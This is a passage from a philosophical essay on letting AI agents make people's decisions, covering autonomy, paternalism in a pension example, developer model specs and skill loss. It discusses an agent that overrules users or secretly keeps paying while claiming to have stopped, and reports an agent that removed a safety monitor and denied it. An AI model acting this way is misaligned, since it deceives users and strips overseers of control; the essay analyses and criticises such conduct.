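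Robert Nozick's experience machine is an imperfect analogy for delegation, because the machine only simulates a life, while a user who moves to a city chosen by an AI really lives there, with real colleagues. A closer analogy is the "result machine" he added in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which would produce in the real world any result that its owner would have produced. He thought people would still be missing something, and he was most disturbed by such machines' "living of our lives for us".

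How much is lost depends on what the AI is helping with. A flat is just as dry if an AI found it. But some things are valuable partly because a person did the work, and an AI can't provide that value by doing the work instead. For example, a couple may treasure a clumsy wedding speech that a friend spent a week writing, and care much less for a better one from a chatbot.

Theories of welfare disagree about whether making their own decisions is good for people in itself. Two people could have lives that match in every outcome and every feeling, except that one made the main decisions and the other had an AI make them. A hedonist must rate the two lives equally. A desire theorist's rating would depend on whether the second person wanted to decide. Anyone who thinks the first life went better for the person living it, regardless of what either person wanted, treats autonomy as part of welfare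 and not only as a means to it.

Even people who agree on that disagree about whether there is value in making one's own bad choices. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it to pursue something worthwhile, so a ruinous choice is no better for being one's own. Cosmos Institute's essay *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* takes the stronger view that the freedom to choose badly is part of what gives choice its meaning. Raz's view seems closer to how people treat those they care about, since they don't congratulate a friend for having chosen a terrible mortgage themselves.

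If autonomy is part of welfare, an AI that aims at the user's welfare has to count it. The AI forecast that staying was worth 50 and moving 60. Suppose having made the decision personally is worth another 15 to this user.

- The AI accepts the offer on its own: 60.
- The user decides alone and stays: 50 + 15 = 65.
- The AI explains its forecast, and the user decides to move: 60 + 15 = 75.

So an AI that understood this user perfectly would explain its choice and then let the user decide, provided the user had time to listen and was willing to be persuaded. "The AI chooses better" can mean that it picks the better job or that the user is better off when the AI decides, and only the first is true in this example.

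### When neither option is better

Kozlovski concludes that people should make decisions for themselves when the options are on a par. He rejects the simpler rule of keeping the important decisions, since people already let software trade their shares and decide who gets a loan. He also rejects the rule of keeping the personal ones. If there were a correct answer about which job suits someone, it would be absurd to ignore it just because the question is personal.

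Kozlovski's argument depends on Ruth Chang's account of what people can do when their reasons don't settle which option to choose. They can commit to one option, and the commitment gives them a reason they didn't have before. Someone who commits to a life in music now has a reason to turn down an accounting job, although nothing about either job has changed. Kozlovski grants that an AI could easily be built to pick one of the jobs, but the user would then have given up a chance to create such a reason.

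The break-even rule gives a similar result. If neither option is better, the AI's information can't improve the choice, and the only benefit of delegating is the effort saved. The user therefore needs to put only a modest value on deciding for it to be worth keeping the decision.

Feeling torn between two options is poor evidence that they are on a par. In Steven Levitt's study, people who felt torn about making a change tossed a coin, and those whose toss favoured the change ended up happier on average. Many of them probably had a better option and couldn't see it. An accurate AI could help by telling users which of their hard choices have a better option.

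It's also unclear that the commitment has to come first. People in arranged marriages often commit wholeheartedly to a spouse someone else chose. A user could likewise let an AI choose accountancy for them and then commit to it fully, though the AI can't make that commitment for them. The danger is that the user drifts into the job without ever taking it up as their own, but this also happens to many people who chose their jobs themselves.

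### The Whispering Earring

*Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott Alexander, 2012) tells the best-known story about this problem. A magical earring whispers advice to its wearer, always in the form "Better for you if you...". Its first advice is to take it off. If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it and starts advising on everything else. The advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have thought of. The earring aims only at the wearer's happiness, so it recommends a half-hearted day's work and an afternoon in bed if that would make the wearer happiest. In the records of 274 wearers, nobody regretted following its advice.

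At first the earring advises only on major decisions. As it gets to know the wearer, it also advises on bedtimes and breakfasts, and eventually directs single muscle movements with hisses and clicks that the wearer comes to follow by reflex. Most wearers end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. Then a visiting sage questions the priests who prepare the dead for burial, and they admit that the wearers' neocortexes, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, had wasted away. The sage puts the earring on, talks to it for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

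Most readers take this as a warning against delegation, but much of its force comes from the wasted brains. One commenter under the post, ari_rahikkala, complained that brain damage makes the earring too easy to refuse, and proposed a harder case. "Consequence Glasses" change how the wearer perceives things. Salad tastes amazing, dishonest salespeople look dishonest, and anyone suggesting a bad career move has an annoying voice. A knob sets the strength of the effect, and the wearer makes every choice. It is hard to say what the glasses take away, but one answer is that they hide the real reasons. A wearer who turns down a bad investment because of an annoying voice, rather than the problems in the accounts, governs their life less by their own reasons than someone who has read the accounts. The commenter would reply that human instincts already work like this, and that evolution shaped them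 for something other than happiness.

The earring is always right, and it warns people to take it off. By the rules of the story, then, everyone who kept it on was worse off for doing so, however rich they became. So the earring isn't an example of an adviser whose control was best for the wearer but took something else from them. Like the AI in the job example that would have handed the decision back, it advises people not to rely on it, but it gives this advice only once and then does as it is asked.

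In a follow-up written within days of the story and quoted in the discussion thread *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)*, Alexander said the story was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself", not about technology that isn't truly part of its user. On this reading, a person with perfect judgement would lose as much as the wearers did, because someone who always sees the best option has nothing left to decide. A fictional commentator supports this reading at the end of the story by remarking that people are lucky to be so foolish, since otherwise their little freedom would be wasted on them.

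The rest of the story supports him less well, because the earring has its own language and talks with the sage, which makes it seem like a separate mind. The idea is also doubtful in itself, since someone who sees at once that they should pull a child out of a pond is no less free for having nothing to weigh up.

In 2026, when chatbots had made the comparison hard to avoid, some readers defended the earring. A person without a working neocortex can't remember a daughter's birthday or argue about money, yet the wearers seem to go on doing such things until they die, so whatever does them must by then be in the earring. If the earring has the wearer's memories and goals and loves the same people, perhaps the wearer has moved there rather than died. This view has some support from Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological continuity,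 whatever causes it. Commenters in 2012 had already mentioned Greg Egan's stories in which people replace their brains with a jewel that has learned to imitate them.

But the jewel copies its owner's choices, while the earring improves on them. Nothing in the story shows that wearers keep traits that make them less happy, so a stubborn, melancholy person might "survive" as a cheerful and flexible one. When another commenter asked why it matters who lives such a good life, as long as somebody does, Alexander asked whether they would swallow a parasitic worm that eats their brain, absorbs their goals and then lives about the same life, only better.

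People who would swallow the worm can also accept the earring, but their answer works only if the adviser has become the wearer. It doesn't apply to AI agents. An agent's user still has a working brain, and the model that runs the agent also runs many other agents, so the model's deliberation is not the user's.

### The case for not minding

Cosmos Institute sets out, and then rejects, the opposite view that people who mind losing control are making a mistake. On this view, people eat and drink too much and fall for the wrong partners. If they are healthier and more satisfied when an algorithm chooses, insisting on autonomy is a bias in favour of process over results.

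There is evidence that people overvalue what they choose themselves. In Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975), office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets, and some picked their ticket while others were handed one. When Langer's team later asked to buy the tickets back, those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. Later researchers haven't always reproduced this gap.

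Part of the resistance to Nozick's machines may also come from a dislike of change. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been inside an experience machine all their lives, and to choose between staying and returning to reality. When he told them nothing about reality, close to half chose to stay. A user who is reluctant to delegate can try the same reversal by imagining that an agent has handled the household contracts well for ten years. A user who wouldn't want the job back, but also wouldn't hand it over today, is probably more attached to the present arrangement than to making the decisions.

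Making a decision oneself can also be painful. For *Tragic Choices* (2009), Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar interviewed American and French parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while doctors had made it for the French parents. The Americans felt worse than the French parents, but were still reluctant to have had doctors decide for them. The interviews fit both a critic's view that this attachment to autonomy is harmful and a defender's view that the parents thought the decision was theirs to make and accepted the pain that came with it.

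The argument from outcomes is strongest for decisions that nobody wanted to make. People with type 1 diabetes used to work out their insulin doses many times a day, and automated pumps now make most of the adjustments. Few of them are likely to have valued those calculations as a way of directing their own lives. The argument is also strong when mistakes harm other people. A father who insists on managing the family's savings himself, and does it badly, keeps his autonomy at his children's financial expense.

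Even if only outcomes matter, something may be lost when the AI decides, because whether the user made the decision can be one of the outcomes. People who say that only outcomes matter usually mean that only things like health, money and pleasure count, which Mill and Nozick deny.

### Autonomy over a whole life

The best argument for delegation is that autonomy matters but delegating doesn't reduce it. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. He thinks it is a feature of a person's life over long periods, and that counting the choices someone makes in a week is a bad way to measure it. A monk who has thought hard about the monastery's rules and wants to live by them may be more autonomous than a shopper who chooses among forty kinds of jam without much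 thought. On this account, a user who reviews the past year and decides what the agent may handle in the next could be highly autonomous while making few daily choices.

Dworkin's account requires the person to remain able to reflect. Mill held that people are not free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Delegation becomes more like that sale as it gets harder to review. The earring's wearers chose to keep it on and could at first have taken it off, but once they obeyed its clicks by reflex, they were no longer capable of holding the January review. An agent that made a user's decisions and also wrote the only account of the year the user read could have a milder version of this effect, without harming the user's brain.

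A commenter on Alexander's post, gjm11, saw this and proposed a rule. They would wear the earring a day or two a week and obey it, but take it off for a month if it ever told them to do something they could see no plausible reason for. They would be delegating a great deal while keeping regular intervals in which to think about it unaided.

People also bind themselves against their own later choices. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Dworkin uses the case to separate liberty from autonomy, because Odysseus has less liberty at the mast but is living by his own considered judgement. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank a savings account that locked their money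 away until a date or an amount that they had set. The account paid no extra interest, so the attraction was the lock itself, and 28% of those offered it opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had risen by about 80% compared with a control group.

An AI agent makes this kind of binding easy. A user could tell it on Sunday not to send any message to a former partner after eleven at night, whatever they say at the time. But at midnight, a lapse can look the same as a change of mind. Delaying the message until morning works in both cases, since a user who has really changed their mind waits only one night. A rule that lasts for years, or that covers a marriage or a career, gives the user's earlier self control over a later self who may know more. Whether the agent may enforce a rule the user now objects to is a question about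 paternalism, which the next section discusses.

### What people will pay to decide

Economists can test whether people will pay to keep control of a decision, though this doesn't show whether control is valuable in itself. People may want control for its own sake, but they also keep it because they expect to choose better than the delegate. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a way to separate the two motives.

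In the first part of their experiment, a participant could choose a project and how much to spend on raising its chance of success, or leave both choices to a partner. The participant stated the least the partner would have to spend for them to hand over the decision. At that point, keeping control and delegating should have been equally attractive. In the second part, the researchers turned both options into lotteries with the same chances and payments, but with nobody in control, and asked what sure sum each was worth. Someone who cared only about the payments would value the two lotteries equally. On average, participants valued the lottery that came from delegating about 17% more. In effect, someone whose own choice amounted to a gamble worth $100 would let the partner decide only if delegating offered a gamble worth about $117. A large majority of participants placed some value on making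 the decision themselves, apart from the payments.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) showed participants logic questions for 15 seconds each and asked them to estimate the chance that they, or an anonymous partner, would answer correctly. Participants then made a series of bets, each on either one of their own questions or one of their partner's, which paid $20 if the answer was correct. Suppose a woman gives herself a 60% chance and her partner 70%. If she bets on herself, she gives up an expected $2 by her own estimate, so overconfidence can't explain her choice. People who wanted only the money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but the participants did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of what they expected to earn from the bets.

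Participants varied widely around that average. In Owens, Grossman and Fackler's 2012 draft of the paper, the most common premium was zero. Just over a quarter of participants would pay to rely on themselves, and some preferred to rely on their partner even at a cost. Participants also chose themselves more often in a version that left out the estimates, so the premium may be larger when people don't have estimates of the odds to look at.

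Both experiments used human partners, and no one seems to have run a version with AI delegates. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran an adapted version of Bartling's experiment in France and Japan to separate three motives: independence from other people's decisions, power over others, and self-reliance, or the wish to carry out one's own decision. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. If that is right, the premium should persist with AI delegates, because a user who leaves a choice to software gives up just as much self-reliance.

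A token amount of control may be enough, however. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), who found that people refused to use algorithms that forecast far better than they did unless they could have a small effect on the result. This is good news for anyone designing a helpful agent, but it also means that a company could satisfy much of the demand for control with a slider that barely changes the outcome.

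Two studies from 2026 asked people directly about AI. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, the researchers measured participants' values and showed them three chatbots' answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. Participants most often wanted to consult the chatbot that argued from their values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. They chose it 40% of the time, more often than a chatbot whose reasoning and recommendation both matched their values. But shared values didn't seem to be enough for participants to let an AI act for them. When the researchers described new tasks, participants chose no chatbot 12% of the time if it would only give advice and 38% of the time if it would act on their behalf.

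Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one task from each area by how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), travel scored highest at 2.40 and mental health and emotional support lowest at 1.51. For almost a third of the emotional support tasks, people wanted the AI to do nothing. Many wanted something in between, like the respondent who asked for an AI that works "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

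People who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted the AI to do less, but the effect was small. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with a drop of 0.08 in how much they wanted the AI to do, while each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with a rise of 0.47. How much a task affected someone's long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference after the researchers controlled for other factors. This is some evidence against the idea that people want to keep the decisions that shape who they are. But the question combined well-being and identity, and tasks such as scheduling appointments are very different from choosing between music and accountancy. The respondents had all used AI before, most of them liked it, and their answers had no practical consequences. They also trusted an AI working alone less than a human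 worker, so their reluctance partly reflects doubts about how well it would do the job.

### What a price can and cannot show

If people will give up control for 15% more money, they don't treat control as sacred. That counts against the view that delegating a decision is always wrong, at least for quiz questions and small projects. But some participants paid for control when they had nothing else to gain, which counts against assuming that nobody values deciding for themselves.

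The price people pay for control doesn't show that control makes their lives go better. Owens and colleagues point out that money lost through a false belief is a loss, while money given up for control might be what the person paid for something they wanted. It might also be the result of a habit they would disown on reflection, as Langer's ticket holders might. If people paid nothing for control, that would be equally hard to interpret, since people pay too little for many things that are good for them.

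Multiplying the price of one decision by the number of decisions in a life also doesn't give the price of them all. Someone who would sell one hour of sleep cheaply wouldn't sell the whole night at the same hourly rate. Suppose a user could delegate 100 similar decisions to an AI that would improve each by 1 point. If making n of them personally is worth 10√n points to the user, each decision they keep matters more as they keep fewer.

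| Decisions the user keeps | Value of deciding | Gain from the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 49 | 70 | 51 | 121 |
| 25 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 4 | 20 | 96 | 116 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

This user loses 0.5 and gains 1 by delegating the first decision, so they should delegate it. Delegating the last would lose them 10. The best arrangement is to delegate 75 decisions and keep 25. A user who valued every decision at 0.5, based on the first, would delegate all 100 and end up no better or worse off than before. To apply the break-even rule, users therefore need to re-estimate the value of deciding as they delegate more decisions. Nobody has measured whether or how fast this value rises, because participants in these experiments sold one small decision at a time and kept control of all the others.

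## May an AI overrule a user for the user's own good?

Suppose a 35-year-old user has an agent that runs the household finances. The user pays $200 a month into a pension, and the employer matches it. The user tells the agent to stop the contributions, but the agent thinks there is an 80% chance the user will regret stopping in old age. A year's pause would give the user $2,400 more to spend and keep $4,800 out of the pension. At 4% a year above inflation, that $4,800 would grow to about $15,600 by the time the user is 65. The agent could respond in five ways.

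| Response | What the agent does | Who settles the matter | Cost to the user if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Stops the contributions at once | The user | None |
| Warn | Gives its forecast and reasons, then does what the user says | The user | A minute's reading |
| Delay | Says it will wait a few days, then stops them unless the user has changed their mind | The user, a little later | Perhaps one more $200 payment |
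| Refuse | Says it won't do it | The user, if there is another way to do it | A phone call, or much more |
| Quietly do otherwise | Says the contributions have stopped but keeps paying | The agent | $200 a month they think they have |

How serious an AI agent's refusal is depends on what else the user can do. Suppose a user asks an agent to cut their pension contributions by $200 a month, and it refuses. If the user can call the pension provider instead, the agent is like a solicitor who declines to draft a foolish will. If only the agent has the password, its refusal is a veto. Disobeying without telling the user is worse than either, because it also leads the user to make other decisions based on a false belief. Someone who thinks they have an extra $200 a month may sign a lease they can't afford.

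*Saving Regret* (2018), by Axel Börsch-Supan and colleagues, reports that almost 60% of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more. An agent that knew nothing about a user could therefore predict regret and be right more often than not. But procrastination explained little of the difference between those who had regrets and those who didn't. Shocks such as unemployment and ill health explained more, and an agent can't foresee most of them thirty years ahead. People can also wish they had more money without thinking they chose wrongly. A user who stopped saving for retirement so they could pay for a parent's care might be short of money at 65 and still say they would do it again.

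### Checking a choice and overruling it

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of paternalism. Soft paternalism means interfering only to check that a choice is informed and voluntary, or to prevent one that isn't. Hard paternalism means overruling even an informed and voluntary choice because it is bad for the person who made it. (Some economists use "soft paternalism" for any gentle steering, which is a different idea.)

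John Stuart Mill accepted soft paternalism. In *On Liberty* he imagines someone about to step onto a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, the official may pull the person back, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, Mill thought an adult in a normal state of mind should only be warned, since only they can judge whether the risk is worth taking. His example therefore supports a warning in the pension case, because stopping a contribution is never so urgent that there is no time to talk, and an 80% forecast is not a certainty.

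The agent should check whether the user knows that the employer's $200 will stop too, whether they have just spoken to a stranger who promised to double their money, and whether they are writing at three in the morning after a row. These checks concern how the user reached the decision. If the agent instead treats the decision itself as proof that the user can't be thinking clearly, soft paternalism becomes hard paternalism, because the user can then pass the check only by agreeing with the agent.

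The agent can delay acting on the user's request as part of the check, since a bad mood usually passes overnight. It should tell the user about the delay and keep it short, because locking away another $200 until retirement matters a great deal to someone who is behind with the rent. A delay is of little use if the user says they have been thinking about the decision for months.

Chatbots can be more persuasive than human experts, so an agent that warns the user five times, with a new chart each time, may pressure the user into giving in. It would be fairer to warn once and include the good reasons for stopping, such as high-interest credit card debt.

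Mill rejected hard paternalism. He held that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling them, although it is a good reason to argue with them or even to beg. One of his reasons was that outsiders who interfere usually get it wrong. A more accurate AI weakens this argument but doesn't remove it. Suppose a million users ask their agents to stop their pension contributions, and the forecast of an 80% chance of regret is correct on average. If the agents overrule everyone, they will overrule 200,000 people who would never have regretted their choice, and the agents can't identify them.

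The philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercion in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that psychologists have shown how bad people are at pursuing their own goals, and that leaving them to fail does not respect them. Conly would allow compulsion only if the choice conflicts with the person's own long-term aims, the measure works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no more efficient measure would achieve the same result. Many governments already do something like this with pensions. Australian employers, for example, must pay into a retirement fund for most workers, who generally can't take the money as wages instead.

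Conly's conditions give the agent less licence than they might seem to. A warning is less burdensome than compulsion and may well be enough, since most people in the British trial of GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. Conly is also defending laws, which apply to everybody and which voters can read, debate and repeal. An agent that keeps paying into one user's pension in effect imposes a law on that person alone, and if it does so without telling them, they can't object.

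Conly's argument is more persuasive when the loss would be large and permanent, as when a user wants to cash in a whole pension and bet it on a football match. Most such requests would fail a check on whether the user was informed and acting freely, but a few users would be sober, well informed and determined, and would pass. Mill would let them place the bet. Conly might not, but she would still need a further argument that an AI company, rather than a legislature, should stop them.

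### When the user asked to be stopped

Suppose the user told the agent in January, "If I ever ask you to stop my pension, don't", and then asked it to stop in June. Paternalism is interference without consent, and this user did consent, at least in January. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. An agent that keeps up the pension payments in June could claim to be giving consented guidance.

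That claim gets weaker as the user's circumstances change. In January the user may not have known that they would lose their job in May. Binding arrangements between people usually allow for such changes. The Philippine savers who locked their money away could still withdraw it in an emergency such as serious illness.

A user who wants to bind themselves should therefore say how long the agent must refuse and any exceptions, for example "make me wait two weeks, unless I've lost my job". The agent can then enforce the two weeks over the user's protests and comply when they are up. If the user gave no terms, the agent would do better to treat "don't" as a request for a delay than as a permanent ban. If it mistakes a ban for a delay, the user can still restart contributions next month, but the opposite mistake could keep money from them for thirty years.

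### Knowing better and having authority

If the user set no such rule, an agent that overrules them is claiming authority over them. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer is known as the service conception, because it holds that an authority's job is to serve the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two main conditions:

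- **Normal justification:** by following the authority, people act better on the reasons they already have than they would by judging for themselves.
- **Independence:** the matter is not one in which deciding for oneself counts for more than deciding well.

Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Members want a well-run marina, the board knows more about running one, and few members need to decide about inflatable toys for themselves, so the rule binds them. On Raz's account, the rule also replaces their own reasons for and against the toys, whereas advice would only add another reason to weigh.

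There is a simple argument for this replacement, though it seems drastic. Suppose a user gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no money decisions right and an agent gets 90 right. If the user follows the agent only when they agree with it, they will make the same decisions they would have made alone and get 70 right. To get 90 right, they have to follow the agent even when it seems wrong. They can do better than 90 by overruling it when they know something it doesn't, but only if they can recognise those occasions.

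The pension agent might meet the normal justification condition on some questions and fail it on others. The financial advice that Choukhmane and colleagues tested, for example, was sound on owning shares but poor after a job loss. An agent like that might deserve authority over which fund the user invests in, but not over whether to pause contributions after a redundancy. The agent must also act on the user's own reasons. If it continued contributions because the pension company wanted them, it would have no authority on this account, however good its forecasts.

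The independence condition also depends on the user's purpose. Few people care about personally choosing between two index funds. A user who wants the $200 a month to help pay for a year of writing a novel is deciding what kind of life to lead, and could reasonably think that making the decision themselves matters more than getting it right.

Kenneth Himma objects that knowing better doesn't give anyone a right to command. A retired fund manager might know far more about pensions than the family next door, and the family might be wise to do whatever she suggests. But she has no right to give them orders, let alone to move their money. Raz's conditions seem to explain when it is sensible to obey, but not whether anyone may demand obedience. Raz accepted that the conditions are not always sufficient and that other moral considerations can matter.

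Himma's objection is especially strong against an agent that overrules its user, because the agent can access the user's money only with the user's permission. Even if the user is foolish to ignore the agent's forecast, permission to carry out instructions doesn't allow the agent to defy them. Similarly, a doctor may not secretly give a patient statins, even if the doctor is right that the patient needs them.

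Raz adds that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority meets the conditions for legitimacy. Users can check within a year whether an agent chose a good energy supplier, but a forecast of regret at 65 takes thirty years to check, and the model that made it will be long out of use by then. An agent's success in choosing energy suppliers is also weak evidence that it will make good decisions about pensions.

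Placani thinks people can rarely meet this requirement. Evidence that an authority helps gives them a reason to act as if it were legitimate, but doesn't let them know that it is. They may have no common scale for comparing a better decision with one they made themselves. What counts as acting better is also often vague. The user might be richer at 65 but have had a worse time in their thirties, and nobody can say exactly how much extra money would make up for that.

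These difficulties matter less when a user chooses to follow the agent, because someone who can stop at any time can reasonably act as if its advice were sound. But an agent that enforces its advice takes away the option to stop, so it would need the knowledge that Placani doubts anyone has.

### Choice engines

An AI can influence a decision without taking it over. In *Brave new world*, Sunstein (2025) discusses "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers choose and that the law might authorise or even require. Sunstein thinks they could greatly improve people's welfare while preserving their autonomy. They could supply missing information and counter the biases that lead to "internalities", the costs people impose on their future selves. For example, a 35-year-old who spends pension money on restaurants will have less to live on at 65. Because consumers care about different things,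 Sunstein wants them to keep a great deal of freedom to choose.

A choice engine for pensions might ask about the user's debts, plans and family, then present a contribution rate that applies unless the user changes it. Defaults like this can strongly affect how people save. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Of these employees, 86% were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired shortly before the change, who had to sign up. But many stayed at the default contribution of 3% of pay, in a very cautious fund, and some of them would probably have saved more had they chosen for themselves. An engine that set a different default for each user could avoid some of this, if it understood them well enough.

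Sunstein lists several dangers. Choice engines might have behavioural biases, both familiar human ones and new ones that nobody can anticipate. The people who deploy them might be badly informed or self-interested, and might exploit the weaknesses the engines are supposed to correct. The engines might also deceive or manipulate, so Sunstein thinks legal safeguards are necessary.

A company's self-interest can be hard to spot in its AI's advice. For example, a pension company that earns a fee on every dollar invested could have an AI that warns everyone who wants to stop contributing, but never suggests stopping to someone with ruinous credit card debt. Every warning might be accurate, so an auditor would have to examine many users' cases to notice that the AI's errors all favour the company. A rule that leaving a default must take no more steps than accepting it would help, but it wouldn't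 reveal whether the AI chooses whom to warn in the company's favour.

British pension law offers another model for steering users. Workers can opt out of their workplace pension, but employers must re-enrol most of them about every three years, and they can then opt out again. An agent could similarly stop the contributions today and ask the user in a year whether to restart them. If the agent's forecast was right, the user loses one year of saving instead of thirty.

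### What developers tell their models to do

AI developers have published rules that bear on the pension case. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 29, 2026 version of the spec, which is organised around five values. One is faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

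Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the OpenAI passage closest to the pension case. OpenAI warns that a model wastes its abilities if it follows instructions only literally, but risks paternalism if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user might regret sending an angry email, for example, the model may say so and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. By the same reasoning, the pension agent should warn the user and then comply.

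OpenAI's rules also leave room for soft paternalism. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. The agent checks whether the user knows an important fact and doesn't judge whether the bill is a good use of money. Preferences that a model infers from earlier conversations may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If a user was keen to save money in March, an agent that remembers this can mention it in June but can't act on it against the user's instructions.

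However, both the 2025 and 2026 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rank the instructions of developers, the businesses that build products on the model, above those of users. A pension company could therefore tell its agent not to process cancellations. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it trusted that developers who restrict users too much would lose out to competitors. This is less reassuring for a workplace pension, since the employer usually picks the provider.

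Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is the corresponding document for the Claude models, and the company describes it as the final authority on how it wants them to behave. *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes its instruction to weigh a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate wants. The January 2026 text also tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and generally to lean towards their autonomy when a legal activity is dangerous only to them. Claude may decline a task, but it must not secretly do a worse job, and by default it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can go elsewhere. A Claude agent could therefore warn the pension user or openly refuse, but could not pretend to have stopped the contributions.

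OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how much they leave to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue. A model that weighs well-being against autonomy case by case can respond better to unusual circumstances, but its user will find it harder to predict when it will refuse. Rules can leave difficult cases unsettled, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so give little guidance on such cases. It is easy to agree that a model should mention the angry email, but harder to say how long an agent should delay a pension instruction, or whether it may raise the subject again after the user has said no.

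Neither company promises that its models will follow these rules. Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document, and OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the update, OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. No one has reported that the agent was acting for a user's good, but a user whose agent quietly kept paying into a pension would face the same disobedience and denial. The simplest protection is for the pension provider to confirm every change to the user directly.

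In its January 2026 text, Anthropic also treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. Claude should act differently if the user has said they want to improve their skills, or if it can reasonably infer that relying on Claude is bad for them. By this standard, an agent may handle a user's pension paperwork for decades if they are glad to be rid of it. If the user has said they want to understand their finances, the agent should show them how the employer's contribution works before it stops the payments.

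## What does delegating do to the people who do it?

A user who has left the household finances to an agent for ten years may be happy with the results but have changed in ways they haven't noticed. They may have become worse at handling money, quicker to accept whatever the agent proposes, and more like everyone else in their choices. Researchers have some evidence for each of these effects, though little of it concerns major personal decisions.

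### Losing skills

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021, then switched it on for some days and off for others. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate on days without AI was 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies. With the AI on, it was 25.3%, still lower than before the AI arrived.

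This observational study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this extra work might explain the result. Detection also fell most at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which may have been partly due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

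A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after they stopped using AI, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

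Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. A temporary effect would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost ability. A doctor who is used to software marking each growth may look less carefully on a day without it.

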